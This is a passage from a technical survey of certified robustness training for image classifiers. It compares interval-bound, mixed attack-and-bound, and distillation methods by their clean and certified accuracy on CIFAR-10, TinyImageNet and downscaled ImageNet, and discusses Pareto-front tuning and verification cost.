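| 1 (IBP) | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

The formulas differ much more when the IBP bounds are very loose. Suppose there is one rival class, the margin on the attacked image is 2, and the IBP margin is −20. The attack loss is then about 0.13 and the IBP loss is about 20.

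| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.11 | 0.21 |

De Palma and colleagues prove that, for the same α, the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses are never larger than the MTL-IBP loss, which helps explain why the methods need different values of α. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, around 0.01 for CC-IBP and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, an α of about 0.5 worked best for all three, probably because branch and bound is less effective at larger radii, so training must tighten the bounds more.

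### Results on CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues trained the usual seven-layer network with each of their three losses. They used eight attack steps at 2/255 and one at 8/255, kept α constant throughout training and certified the results with branch and bound. The table compares their results with the best earlier ones they found for the other methods. At 2/255, the IBP and SABR results come from a network twice as wide.

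| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06% | 56.18% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| SABR | 79.89% | 63.28% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61% | 61.65% | 53.97% | 35.04% |

At 2/255, every mixed loss beat IBP by at least 11 points in clean accuracy and 5 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, the mixed losses raised clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points but barely changed certified accuracy. SortNet, a network whose design limits how far an input change can move its outputs, did better than the mixed losses at 8/255, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, but was well behind them at 2/255.

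The differences between the mixed losses are small. De Palma and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, which they say is common in the field. This can make results look slightly better than they would on new images. Kaulen and colleagues retuned several methods and found that recent progress had been smaller than the original papers suggested.

On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues also retuned SABR and obtained results similar to those of their own losses. This supports their view that the ability to adjust the balance between interval bounds and attacks matters more than the formula used to combine them.

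The rest of the training procedure also matters. Fan and Li had already tried the MTL-IBP formula in 2021, with α fixed at 0.5, as a baseline for a more complicated method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds certified their network on 26.22% of the test images. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61% with the same α. They attribute the improvement partly to using Shi and colleagues' starting weights and penalties.

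### A closer estimate is not always better

SABR was designed to estimate the worst loss in the box more accurately. To test whether a more accurate estimate produces a better network, De Palma and colleagues held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks on the rest with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of α at each radius. They then ran branch and bound on 100 of the held-out images for 15 seconds per rival class, which gave a fairly close upper bound on the worst loss.

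They ranked the networks by the sum of this bound and the clean loss. The best networks were not always those whose training loss came closest to the bound. At 2/255, the best results came from training losses above the bound, so those losses must have overestimated the true worst loss. At 8/255, the best results came from training losses below the bound, but those losses need not have underestimated the true worst loss, because the bound itself may have been too high.

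The experiment used few images and short verification runs, but it suggests that a training loss that is too high can be useful if it makes the finished network easier to verify. If so, α should not be chosen to make the loss as accurate as possible.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer design as the student. It is more accurate than the student and withstands attacks better, but a verifier can prove little about its robustness.

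De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's features differ from the teacher's. The features are the values of the last hidden layer. The loss is

CC-IBP loss + β · Σ max[(a_i − t_i)², (b_i − t_i)²], with the sum over all features i.

t_i is the teacher's value for feature i on the unmodified image. a_i is a weighted average of the student's value on the attacked image, with weight 1 − α, and the lower IBP limit, with weight α. b_i is the same average with the upper limit in place of the lower one. At α = 0, the penalty is the squared distance between the student's features on the attacked image and the teacher's features. At α = 1, it is an upper bound on the largest such squared distance in the box. De Palma set β to 5 divided by the number of features.

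AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, compares class probabilities instead of features. Its loss is

One such loss is (1 − α) · KL(p, q) + α · IBP loss, where KL(p, q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), summed over all classes i.

The teacher's probabilities p come from the unmodified image and the student's probabilities q from the attacked image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when p and q are identical. The first term is not necessarily a lower bound on the worst loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss.

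The teacher also limits how confident the student should be. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows, however large it already is. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 10%, the distillation term favours a margin of log 8, or about 2.1, between them and penalises a larger one. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

The student has to be trained on attacked images to learn robustness from the teacher. When Melis and colleagues left out the IBP term and used only unmodified images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's accuracy against AutoAttack was 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. With attacked images, the student reached 73.62%.

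The next table shows the certified training results. De Palma's figures are averages over six runs, and certification used branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image. The last two rows come from Melis and colleagues, who trained both methods in Mao and colleagues' CTBENCH library with the same teachers and settings, and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image for certification.

| Method and source | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
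|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, De Palma | 79.83% | 63.51% | 54.13% | 34.89% |
| CC-Dist, De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| CC-Dist, Melis and colleagues | 81.04% | 59.80% | 54.32% | 34.55% |
| AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.20% | 53.49% | 35.60% |

De Palma found that distillation improved clean accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9 points at 2/255. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs. Adding a similar penalty to SABR and MTL-IBP helped at 2/255 but made no clear difference at 8/255.

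The students were much easier to certify than their teachers. At 2/255, De Palma certified 64.4% of the first 500 test images for a student and 1.2% for its teacher. At 8/255, the figures were 35.8% and 0%. But the students were less accurate on unmodified images, by 6.7 percentage points at 2/255 and 23 at 8/255.

In the shared set-up at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist's. Most of this lead probably comes from the set-up, because De Palma's own CC-Dist networks had 4.6 points more certified accuracy than the CC-Dist networks in the shared set-up, far more than the variation between runs. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT for both methods, and they acknowledge that more tuning could improve CC-Dist. With each method's own designers choosing its settings, CC-Dist had 2.4 points more clean accuracy and AD-CERT had 0.7 points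 more certified accuracy.

Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05%. This small lead is uncertain because MTL-IBP's results varied by about 0.9 points, though AD-CERT's varied by only 0.15.

### The cost of certifying afterwards

Networks trained with mixed losses need a more precise verifier than networks trained on interval bounds alone. Müller and colleagues showed this by training SABR networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and checking the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with IBP, a linear relaxation and a complete verifier. At λ = 1, all three certified nearly the same number of images. As λ fell, the number that IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the complete verifier at first certified more. The linear relaxation lost precision more slowly than IBP but, like IBP, did not benefit from the networks' higher accuracy.

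Anyone who cannot run a complete verifier may therefore lose certified accuracy by switching from IBP to a mixed loss with a small λ or α. This matters most when a system needs a certificate for each new image. Two passes through an IBP-trained network are often enough to certify an image, but branch and bound can take minutes and still reach no answer. A system that acts only on certified answers and sends the rest to a person might be too slow to be useful if it relied on branch and bound.

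Slow verification also makes the settings harder to choose. A low mixed loss does not show that a network can be certified, and completely verifying every candidate would take too long. Melis and colleagues needed about three days to verify one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. While tuning α, they relied on quicker measures, such as the share of undecided ReLUs and the number of images that IBP could certify.

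The usual reply is that a complete verifier only has to run after training and that its proofs are just as sound. Müller and colleagues argue that their experiment shows IBP regularises networks more strongly than provable robustness requires. The verifier also doesn't have to run its slowest method, branch and bound, on every image. Melis and colleagues first try to find a successful attack, then try IBP and two linear relaxations, and use branch and bound only for images that are still undecided. This answers the objection for measuring a network's robustness on a fixed test set, but a system that must certify new images quickly still has to wait for the difficult ones.

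Such a system can use a larger α instead. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues trained an MTL-IBP network with α = 0.5 for which IBP alone certified 34.61% of the test images, less than a percentage point below their best MTL-IBP result with the complete verifier. On TinyImageNet, their three losses gave higher certified accuracy than any earlier result, even without complete verification. Depending on a slow verifier is a bigger drawback on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the best values of α are close to zero and the mixed losses improve most on IBP.

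## Measuring the trade-off as a curve

Changing α in a mixed loss trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and every other certified training method has a setting with a similar effect. In plain IBP it is κ, the weight of the clean loss, and in SABR it is λ, the relative size of the small box. With any method, researchers can also train at a larger radius than the test radius. One method can therefore produce many different networks, but researchers have usually published the clean and certified accuracy of only one.

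Such single results can mislead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR's published clean accuracy is more than three percentage points higher than IBP's, with no loss of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues later found settings for plain IBP that remove this lead. SABR also improves with better settings, so a fair comparison needs each method's best results across the whole range of trade-offs.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

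One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. Take three networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by De Palma and colleagues | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% |

Both MTL-IBP networks dominate the IBP network. Neither dominates the other, because one has 1.3 points more clean accuracy and the other has 1.2 points more certified accuracy. The two MTL-IBP networks therefore form the Pareto front of the three, and the choice between them depends on how much someone values clean accuracy relative to certified accuracy.

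A training method's front consists of the networks that no other network from the same method dominates. A published front is an estimate because nobody can train every possible network, and better settings can move it outwards.

Many settings produce networks that are not on the front. Shrinking SABR's box at first raised both standard and certified accuracy, and Mao and colleagues saw the same when they lowered α in MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The trade-off begins only when certified accuracy starts to fall.

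### Tuning for certified accuracy alone

In their CTBENCH comparison, Mao and colleagues tuned six certified training methods on the same network and checked the results with the same complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. They searched a fixed grid of values for the weight penalty, the share of clean loss and each method's own parameters, and in one benchmark also for the training radius. They tuned for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus.

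Much of the newer methods' lead over IBP disappeared after tuning. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best published certified accuracy was 0.52 points above IBP's, but the gap was 0.15 points after tuning. IBP's certified accuracy rose from 93.10% to 93.80%. Most of this rise seems to come from the new settings, since the old settings gave 93.18% in the new program.

Some of the other gains were movements along the curve. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP gained 0.8 to 1.2 points of certified accuracy over their published results but lost 1.3 to 2.7 points of clean accuracy. Someone who cares more about clean accuracy would prefer the older networks.

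### Searching for the whole front

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the Pareto front between accuracy and provable robustness. They compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the usual seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, and varied almost every setting at once, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the weight penalties, the lengths of the clean warm-up and the ε ramp, the training radius, and each method's own parameters.

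Trying every combination of settings would be impossible, so they used Bayesian optimisation. The program first trains networks with ten random combinations. It then fits two statistical models, which predict the clean and certified accuracy of untried combinations and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Next, it picks the combination with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. With two accuracies, this is the area covered by all pairs of values that at least one network trained so far matches or beats. The program trains a network with those settings, updates the models and repeats.

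Kaulen and colleagues did three runs of 100 trials for each method on each benchmark, using a different random seed for each run. They also set minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to avoid wasting trials on extreme trade-offs.

To save time during the search, Kaulen and colleagues estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the networks on the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When several networks had nearly identical accuracies, they checked only one.

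This shortcut worked well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the quick and complete verifiers ranked the final networks in almost the same order. It was less reliable at 2/255, where the rank correlation between the two verifiers' results for MTL-IBP was only 0.33 over ten networks (1 would mean the same order). The search may therefore have missed good MTL-IBP networks whose robustness only branch and bound can prove.

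### Old and new results

The table lists clean accuracy first, then certified accuracy. The last column shows a network that Kaulen and colleagues chose from their fronts for comparison with the earlier publication.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier publication | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
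| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.95 / 63.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
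| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.29 / 34.49 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 |

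In nine of the twelve rows, the retuned network dominates the previously published one. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences of more than half a point, because the standard deviation of accuracy across three training seeds was as high as half a point. Their software does not seem to explain the gains. When they used it to run the published MTL-IBP settings for 2/255, clean accuracy was 80.04%, almost the same as the published 80.11%.

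SABR on TinyImageNet improved the most, gaining almost 12 points in clean accuracy and more than 8 in certified accuracy. The size of the small box, which λ sets, probably explains much of the gain. Mao and colleagues mostly kept λ at its published value and used 0.4 here, while the best networks in the new search had λ between 0.001 and 0.002. The search excluded values below 0.001, so an even smaller box might do better.

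CROWN-IBP also gained a lot on CIFAR-10, but Mao and colleagues' figures come from a different version of the method as well as different settings. They used loss fusion, the shortcut that bounds the loss directly, while Kaulen and colleagues left it out because CROWN-IBP generally did better without it. In earlier tests at 2/255, Shi and colleagues kept CROWN-IBP's linear bound to the end of training and got a certified accuracy of 56.39% without loss fusion and 39.56% with it.

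### SABR and MTL-IBP at small radii

The next table shows the two ends of each front, again as clean and certified accuracy.

| Method | 2/255: highest clean | 2/255: highest certified | 8/255: highest clean | 8/255: highest certified | TinyImageNet: highest clean | TinyImageNet: highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
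| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At radius 2/255, the SABR network with 79.90% clean and 64.49% certified accuracy has higher clean and certified accuracy than every IBP and CROWN-IBP network on these fronts. One SABR network does the same on TinyImageNet. Mixing intervals with attacks therefore improves on even well-tuned older methods at small radii.

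Kaulen and colleagues recommend SABR for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. The TinyImageNet results clearly support this, since SABR's best clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher than MTL-IBP's and its best certified accuracy is 1.8 points lower. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR leads by 1.6 points in clean accuracy, but MTL-IBP's 0.12-point lead in certified accuracy is too small to be meaningful.

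The comparison leaves out the two distillation methods from 2026. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's CC-Dist did about as well as the retuned SABR network that reached 81.96% clean accuracy without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist reached 43.86% clean and 27.61% certified accuracy. It beats the SABR network with the highest clean accuracy on both measures, although MTL-IBP still certifies more images.

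AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, has the highest certified accuracy of all these methods at 2/255, but it leads the best MTL-IBP network by only 0.6 points. The two distillation papers each report only one trade-off per benchmark, so it is still unclear how far distillation would move the front with the same search.

### The stall at 8/255

All four methods contribute networks to the combined front on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks with the highest clean accuracy come from IBP and CROWN-IBP, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better when certified accuracy matters more. Plain IBP has the largest hypervolume (0.213) under the quick verifiers used in the search, followed by CROWN-IBP (0.207), MTL-IBP (0.203) and SABR (0.194).

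The search may slightly understate SABR's performance because it capped λ at 0.5. Mao and colleagues had used 0.7 at this radius and certified 35.34% of the images, compared with at most 34.96% in the new search. The difference is too small to change the overall comparison.

Certified accuracy has hardly risen in five years, from 34.97% for the 2021 IBP result in the table to 35.74% for the best network in the 2026 search. AD-CERT did about as well as that network. Clean accuracy has improved more. CC-Dist is 6.2 points ahead of the 2021 network at almost the same certified accuracy, but plain IBP with better settings gains 3.7 of those points.

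Mao and colleagues also compared networks from six training methods at 8/255 and found that they tend to succeed and fail on the same images. All six networks were certifiably robust on 2,268 of the 10,000 test images, and no network was certifiably robust on 5,206. If the networks' successes had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 18 and 766. Some images therefore seem to be hard for every method based on intervals.

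The stall at 36% applies to interval training of ordinary ReLU networks, not to the benchmark as a whole. SortNet, whose design limits how far its outputs can move, reached about 40% certified accuracy and dominates most of the interval-trained networks at this radius, including the one with the highest certified accuracy.

The pattern is similar on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all have networks on the combined front with nearly the same accuracies. Retuned IBP reached 98.55% clean and 93.89% certified accuracy, while SABR reached 98.77% and 93.43%. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that interval training is close to its limit in this setting and advise caution about small reported improvements.

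### Which settings matter

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much each setting contributed to the variation in each accuracy. κ was among the most important settings for IBP on all three benchmarks. Many researchers had dropped the clean loss and trained on the interval loss alone, with κ = 0. In the 8/255 search, multiplying out the listed settings gives a final κ of about 0.46 for the network with the highest certified accuracy, 0.50 for one in the middle of the front and 0.72 for the one with the highest clean accuracy. The first two are close to the 1/2 that Gowal and colleagues recommended in 2018.

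In CROWN-IBP, the final value of β, which sets the linear bound's share of the interval loss, also mattered on CIFAR-10. The best values were close to 1 at a radius of 2/255 and close to 0 at 8/255. This agrees with the earlier evidence that tighter bounds help at small radii but not at large ones.

For SABR and MTL-IBP, λ and α strongly affected the trade-off, as expected, but so did the attack radius. At 2/255, the listed networks were trained with attacks in a box about two to three times as wide as the nominal one. A larger attack box makes the attack stronger without widening the interval bounds, so it shifts the balance towards resistance to attacks. The best MTL-IBP networks also started with four or five epochs of ordinary training, while earlier work had used at most one.

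A much simpler search would have found some of these results. Kaulen and colleagues took De Palma and colleagues' published settings for MTL-IBP and varied only α, trying 20 values between 0.000001 and 1. At 8/255, the curve was about as good as the one from the full search, but at 2/255 the full search found better networks by changing several settings together. The simpler search also requires someone to have already found good settings to start from.

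The choice of network had less effect than one might expect from the theory about width. In a smaller test at 2/255, a wider CNN7 gave very good trade-offs, but more than half of SABR's combined front still came from the standard width. This test allowed only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

### A different radius for each image

IBP normally uses the same radius for every training image, although some images lie much closer to a decision boundary than others. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, proposed ACERT, which adapts the radius to each image. For an image x, let

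E(x) = the largest radius, up to a fixed limit, at which IBP can certify x.

ACERT computes the interval loss on the box with radius E(x). If the network misclassifies the image, E(x) is zero and the interval loss becomes the ordinary loss. If IBP can certify the image at the limit, the loss is the same as in IBP training at that radius. In the two-pixel network from the worked example, the guaranteed margin is 0.6 − 4ε with elision, so E(x) = 0.15.

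The guaranteed margin never rises as the box grows, so a standard root-finding routine can locate E(x) with a few extra interval passes. Training then tries to increase it. If m is the smallest guaranteed margin over all rival classes and θ is a weight, then, where the derivatives exist and the margin falls strictly with ε,

∂E/∂θ = −(∂m/∂θ) / (∂m/∂ε), with both derivatives on the right taken at ε = E(x).

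Since ∂m/∂ε is negative, any small weight change that raises the margin at the current radius also increases the radius. Nurlanov and colleagues found that two root-finding iterations were accurate enough, but each training step still took about 3.3 times as long as with IBP.

Robustness was measured as the average certified radius, expressed as a percentage of the limit, with misclassified images counted as zero. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 8.8/255, and only IBP was used for certification.

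| Method | κ | Clean | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 48.94% | 41.23% |
| IBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 40.70% |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 41.80% |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 41.20% |

Most of the improvement over the usual IBP network doesn't require adaptive radii. Raising IBP's κ to 0.8 adds 13.9 points of clean accuracy and lowers the average radius by only half a point. ACERT with κ = 0.25 is better than this IBP network on both measures, but only by 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of radius. Its advantage is larger at high clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy, ACERT's average radius is 18% of the limit, compared with 9% for IBP.

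These figures cannot be compared with certified accuracy at a fixed radius. A network that IBP can certify on every image at half the limit has an average radius of 50%, but its certified accuracy at the full limit could be zero. Nurlanov and colleagues also varied only κ for IBP. It is an open question whether adaptive radii would still help after a search like Kaulen and colleagues'.

*BernBRS* (November 2026), a paper on networks with Bernstein polynomials as activation functions, uses a simpler rule in which all images share one radius. Training starts at a tenth of the target radius. After each epoch, if IBP certifies at least 80% of a fixed set of 2,000 test-set images, the radius grows by a quarter, up to the target. Otherwise it shrinks by a fifth.

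### Tuning on the test images

Like De Palma and colleagues, Mao and colleagues chose their settings by results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues also did this in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, although they call the practice "clearly problematic".

The best result out of many is partly luck. With 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If 300 equally good networks were each tested on a separate random set of this size, the best one would look about 1.4 points better than it really was. The actual effect of chance in the choice of test images should be smaller, because all the networks are tested on the same images and tend to succeed on the same ones.

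Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside as a validation set. They used these images to choose the settings, then measured accuracy on the test set. At 2/255, the original fronts strictly dominated the new ones for all four methods, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. They conclude that previous evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. Part of the drop could instead come from training the networks on a fifth less data.

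The bias affects all the methods, so it probably distorts their ranking less than their absolute accuracies. However, a search with 300 trials is more likely to benefit from luck than trying a few settings by hand. Luck could therefore explain some of the retuned networks' smaller gains over published results, such as SABR's 1.3-point gain in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but not SABR's gain of almost 12 points in clean accuracy on TinyImageNet.

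## How far the method scales

A claim that certified training scales can refer to the compute needed for a training step, the compute needed for the final proof, or the accuracy that remains as images, classes and networks grow. For IBP, the main obstacle is accuracy. Its training steps take little compute, and its proofs can take just as little, although the most accurate networks need slower proofs.

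### The cost of a training step

On Gowal and colleagues' small MNIST network, a training epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP and about two minutes with an earlier certified method by Wong and colleagues, which bounds the worst-case loss through linear programming. The earlier method took about 34 times as long even with an approximation that speeds it up.

The difference in speed determined which networks each method could train. Gowal and colleagues used three network designs for CIFAR-10, with 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units. They could not scale Wong and colleagues' method beyond the 47,000-unit network, but with IBP they trained all three, as well as the ImageNet network with 1.8 million hidden units.

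In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) measured the time and memory IBP training needs for four network designs on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. An epoch took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as in ordinary training and used 1.6 to 2.6 times as much memory. For the usual seven-layer network, the time ratio was 1.9 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 2.0 on TinyImageNet, which has 200.

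Cullen and colleagues write that both IBP and linear relaxations take too much time and memory to be feasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data. The measurements support this for linear relaxations, many of which ran out of memory, but not for IBP.

### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's separate calculation for each class is affordable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues removed this cost with loss fusion. If m_j is the margin over class j, let

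S = 1 + Σ exp(−m_j), so that cross-entropy = log S.

S is a single number, however many classes there are. IBP first computes a lower and an upper limit for each margin m_j. Between those limits, exp(−m_j) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Adding these lines together, plus 1, gives a linear function of the margins that is never smaller than S. A single backward substitution then turns it into a linear function of the pixels, which is easy to maximise over the ε-box.

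Fusion can also make the bound tighter. Suppose two rival classes have margins 1 + v and 1 − v, where v ranges from −1 to 1. Bounding each margin separately sets both to 0 and gives a loss of log(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.10, even though no image makes both margins 0 at once. A tighter bound uses the fact that exp(−m) is at most 1 − 0.432m for m between 0 and 2. Since the two margins always add up to 2, the sum inside the logarithm, S, is at most 1 + 2 − 0.865 = 2.135. The loss is therefore at most 0.76, which is the true worst case.

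Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never worse than the loss computed from the same limits on the margins. In practice those limits come from IBP, and CROWN-IBP without fusion computes tighter ones. The fused bound is therefore at least as good as IBP's but can be worse than that of ordinary CROWN-IBP, which may be why CROWN-IBP generally did better on CIFAR-10 without fusion.

The table shows Xu and colleagues' training times per epoch on four graphics processors. ResNeXt and WideResNet are more complex than CNN7, the seven-layer network.

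| Network and dataset | Ordinary | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no fusion | CROWN-IBP, loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7, CIFAR-10 | 11.9 s | 22.2 s | 56.1 s | 33.4 s |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 14.8 s | 32.4 s | 132.7 s | 55.8 s |
| CNN7, TinyImageNet | 56.7 s | 112.1 s | out of memory | 163.3 s |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 133.1 s | 407.7 s | out of memory | 635.5 s |

CROWN-IBP with fusion took about 1.5 times as long as IBP in these tests. Without fusion, none of the four designs fitted into memory on TinyImageNet.

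### The cost of the final proof

Verifying a network trained with a mixed loss can take longer than training it when the verification needs branch and bound. De Palma needed about four days on one GPU to train a network on 64×64 ImageNet photographs and about 12 days to verify it. Training on CIFAR-10 took about five hours.

Twelve days for 50,000 validation images is an average of about 21 seconds each. More than 70% of these images needed no proof because the network misclassified them even without an attack, so the average for the rest was over a minute.

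Having 1,000 classes also makes the verifier's problem larger. De Palma's verifier checks all rival classes at once by adding layers that compute the smallest margin. Each pairwise comparison needs a ReLU, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so finding the smallest of 999 margins this way takes at least 998 extra ReLUs. De Palma therefore left out every class that IBP or CROWN had already ruled out.

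Some of the time researchers spend on verification doesn't affect their conclusions. In the search for Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours on SABR networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds would have reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing the fronts. They describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude, but these two totals fell by factors of about six and seven.

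On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be about 250 seconds to give the same fronts. Reducing the number of training runs did more harm, because the search kept finding better settings throughout.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images. Their timings support this for comparisons between training methods. But a shorter limit does not make a difficult image easier to certify, and even 208 hours is a long time to spend on a test set of 10,000 small images.

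### Accuracy on small ImageNet photographs

In 2018, IBP reached 15.96% clean and 6.13% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, at a perturbation radius of ε = 1/255. The table shows later results for the same image size and radius. The SABR result comes from De Palma and colleagues, who tuned SABR alongside their own three losses. The two 2026 results are De Palma's averages over six runs.

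| Method | Year | Clean | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2020 | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 14.79% | 9.54% |
| CC-IBP | 2023 | 19.62% | 11.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 2023 | 20.15% | 12.13% |
| SABR | 2023 | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| Exp-IBP | 2023 | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| CC-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 26.41% | 13.56% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Certified accuracy has more than doubled since 2018, and clean accuracy has risen by almost 13 percentage points. Nearly all the gain in clean accuracy came after researchers began to mix interval bounds with attacks. The three losses from 2023 gave higher certified accuracy than any earlier method, even without a complete verifier.

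Verification time limited these results. De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, because smaller values would have made verification too slow. They suspected that smaller values would give better trade-offs. In 2026, De Palma reduced α for CC-IBP to 0.005, which raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and certified accuracy by 1.7, though a wider last hidden layer may have contributed. Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher then added only 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 of certified accuracy.

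The teacher had the same design as the student and reached 40.30% clean accuracy, compared with 28.17% for the student in the first run. Provable robustness therefore reduced clean accuracy by 30% relative to the teacher. On TinyImageNet, with the same radius and image size but only 200 classes, the reduction was about 7%. This suggests that IBP works poorly with a large number of classes, although the two datasets also differ in other ways and De Palma used different training schedules for them.

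The teacher's 40.30% is low for this dataset. Gowal and colleagues' ordinary network reached 51.16% in 2018, so a seven-layer network may be too small. However, larger networks do not reliably help certified training. Xu and colleagues used IBP to train DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These networks reached certified accuracies of 29.59% to 30.41%, slightly below the seven-layer network's 30.44%. With fused linear bounds, the seven-layer network led by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The WideResNet did best only on TinyImageNet. Interval bounds get looser with depth, which probably cancels much of the benefit of a deeper network.

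### Full-size photographs

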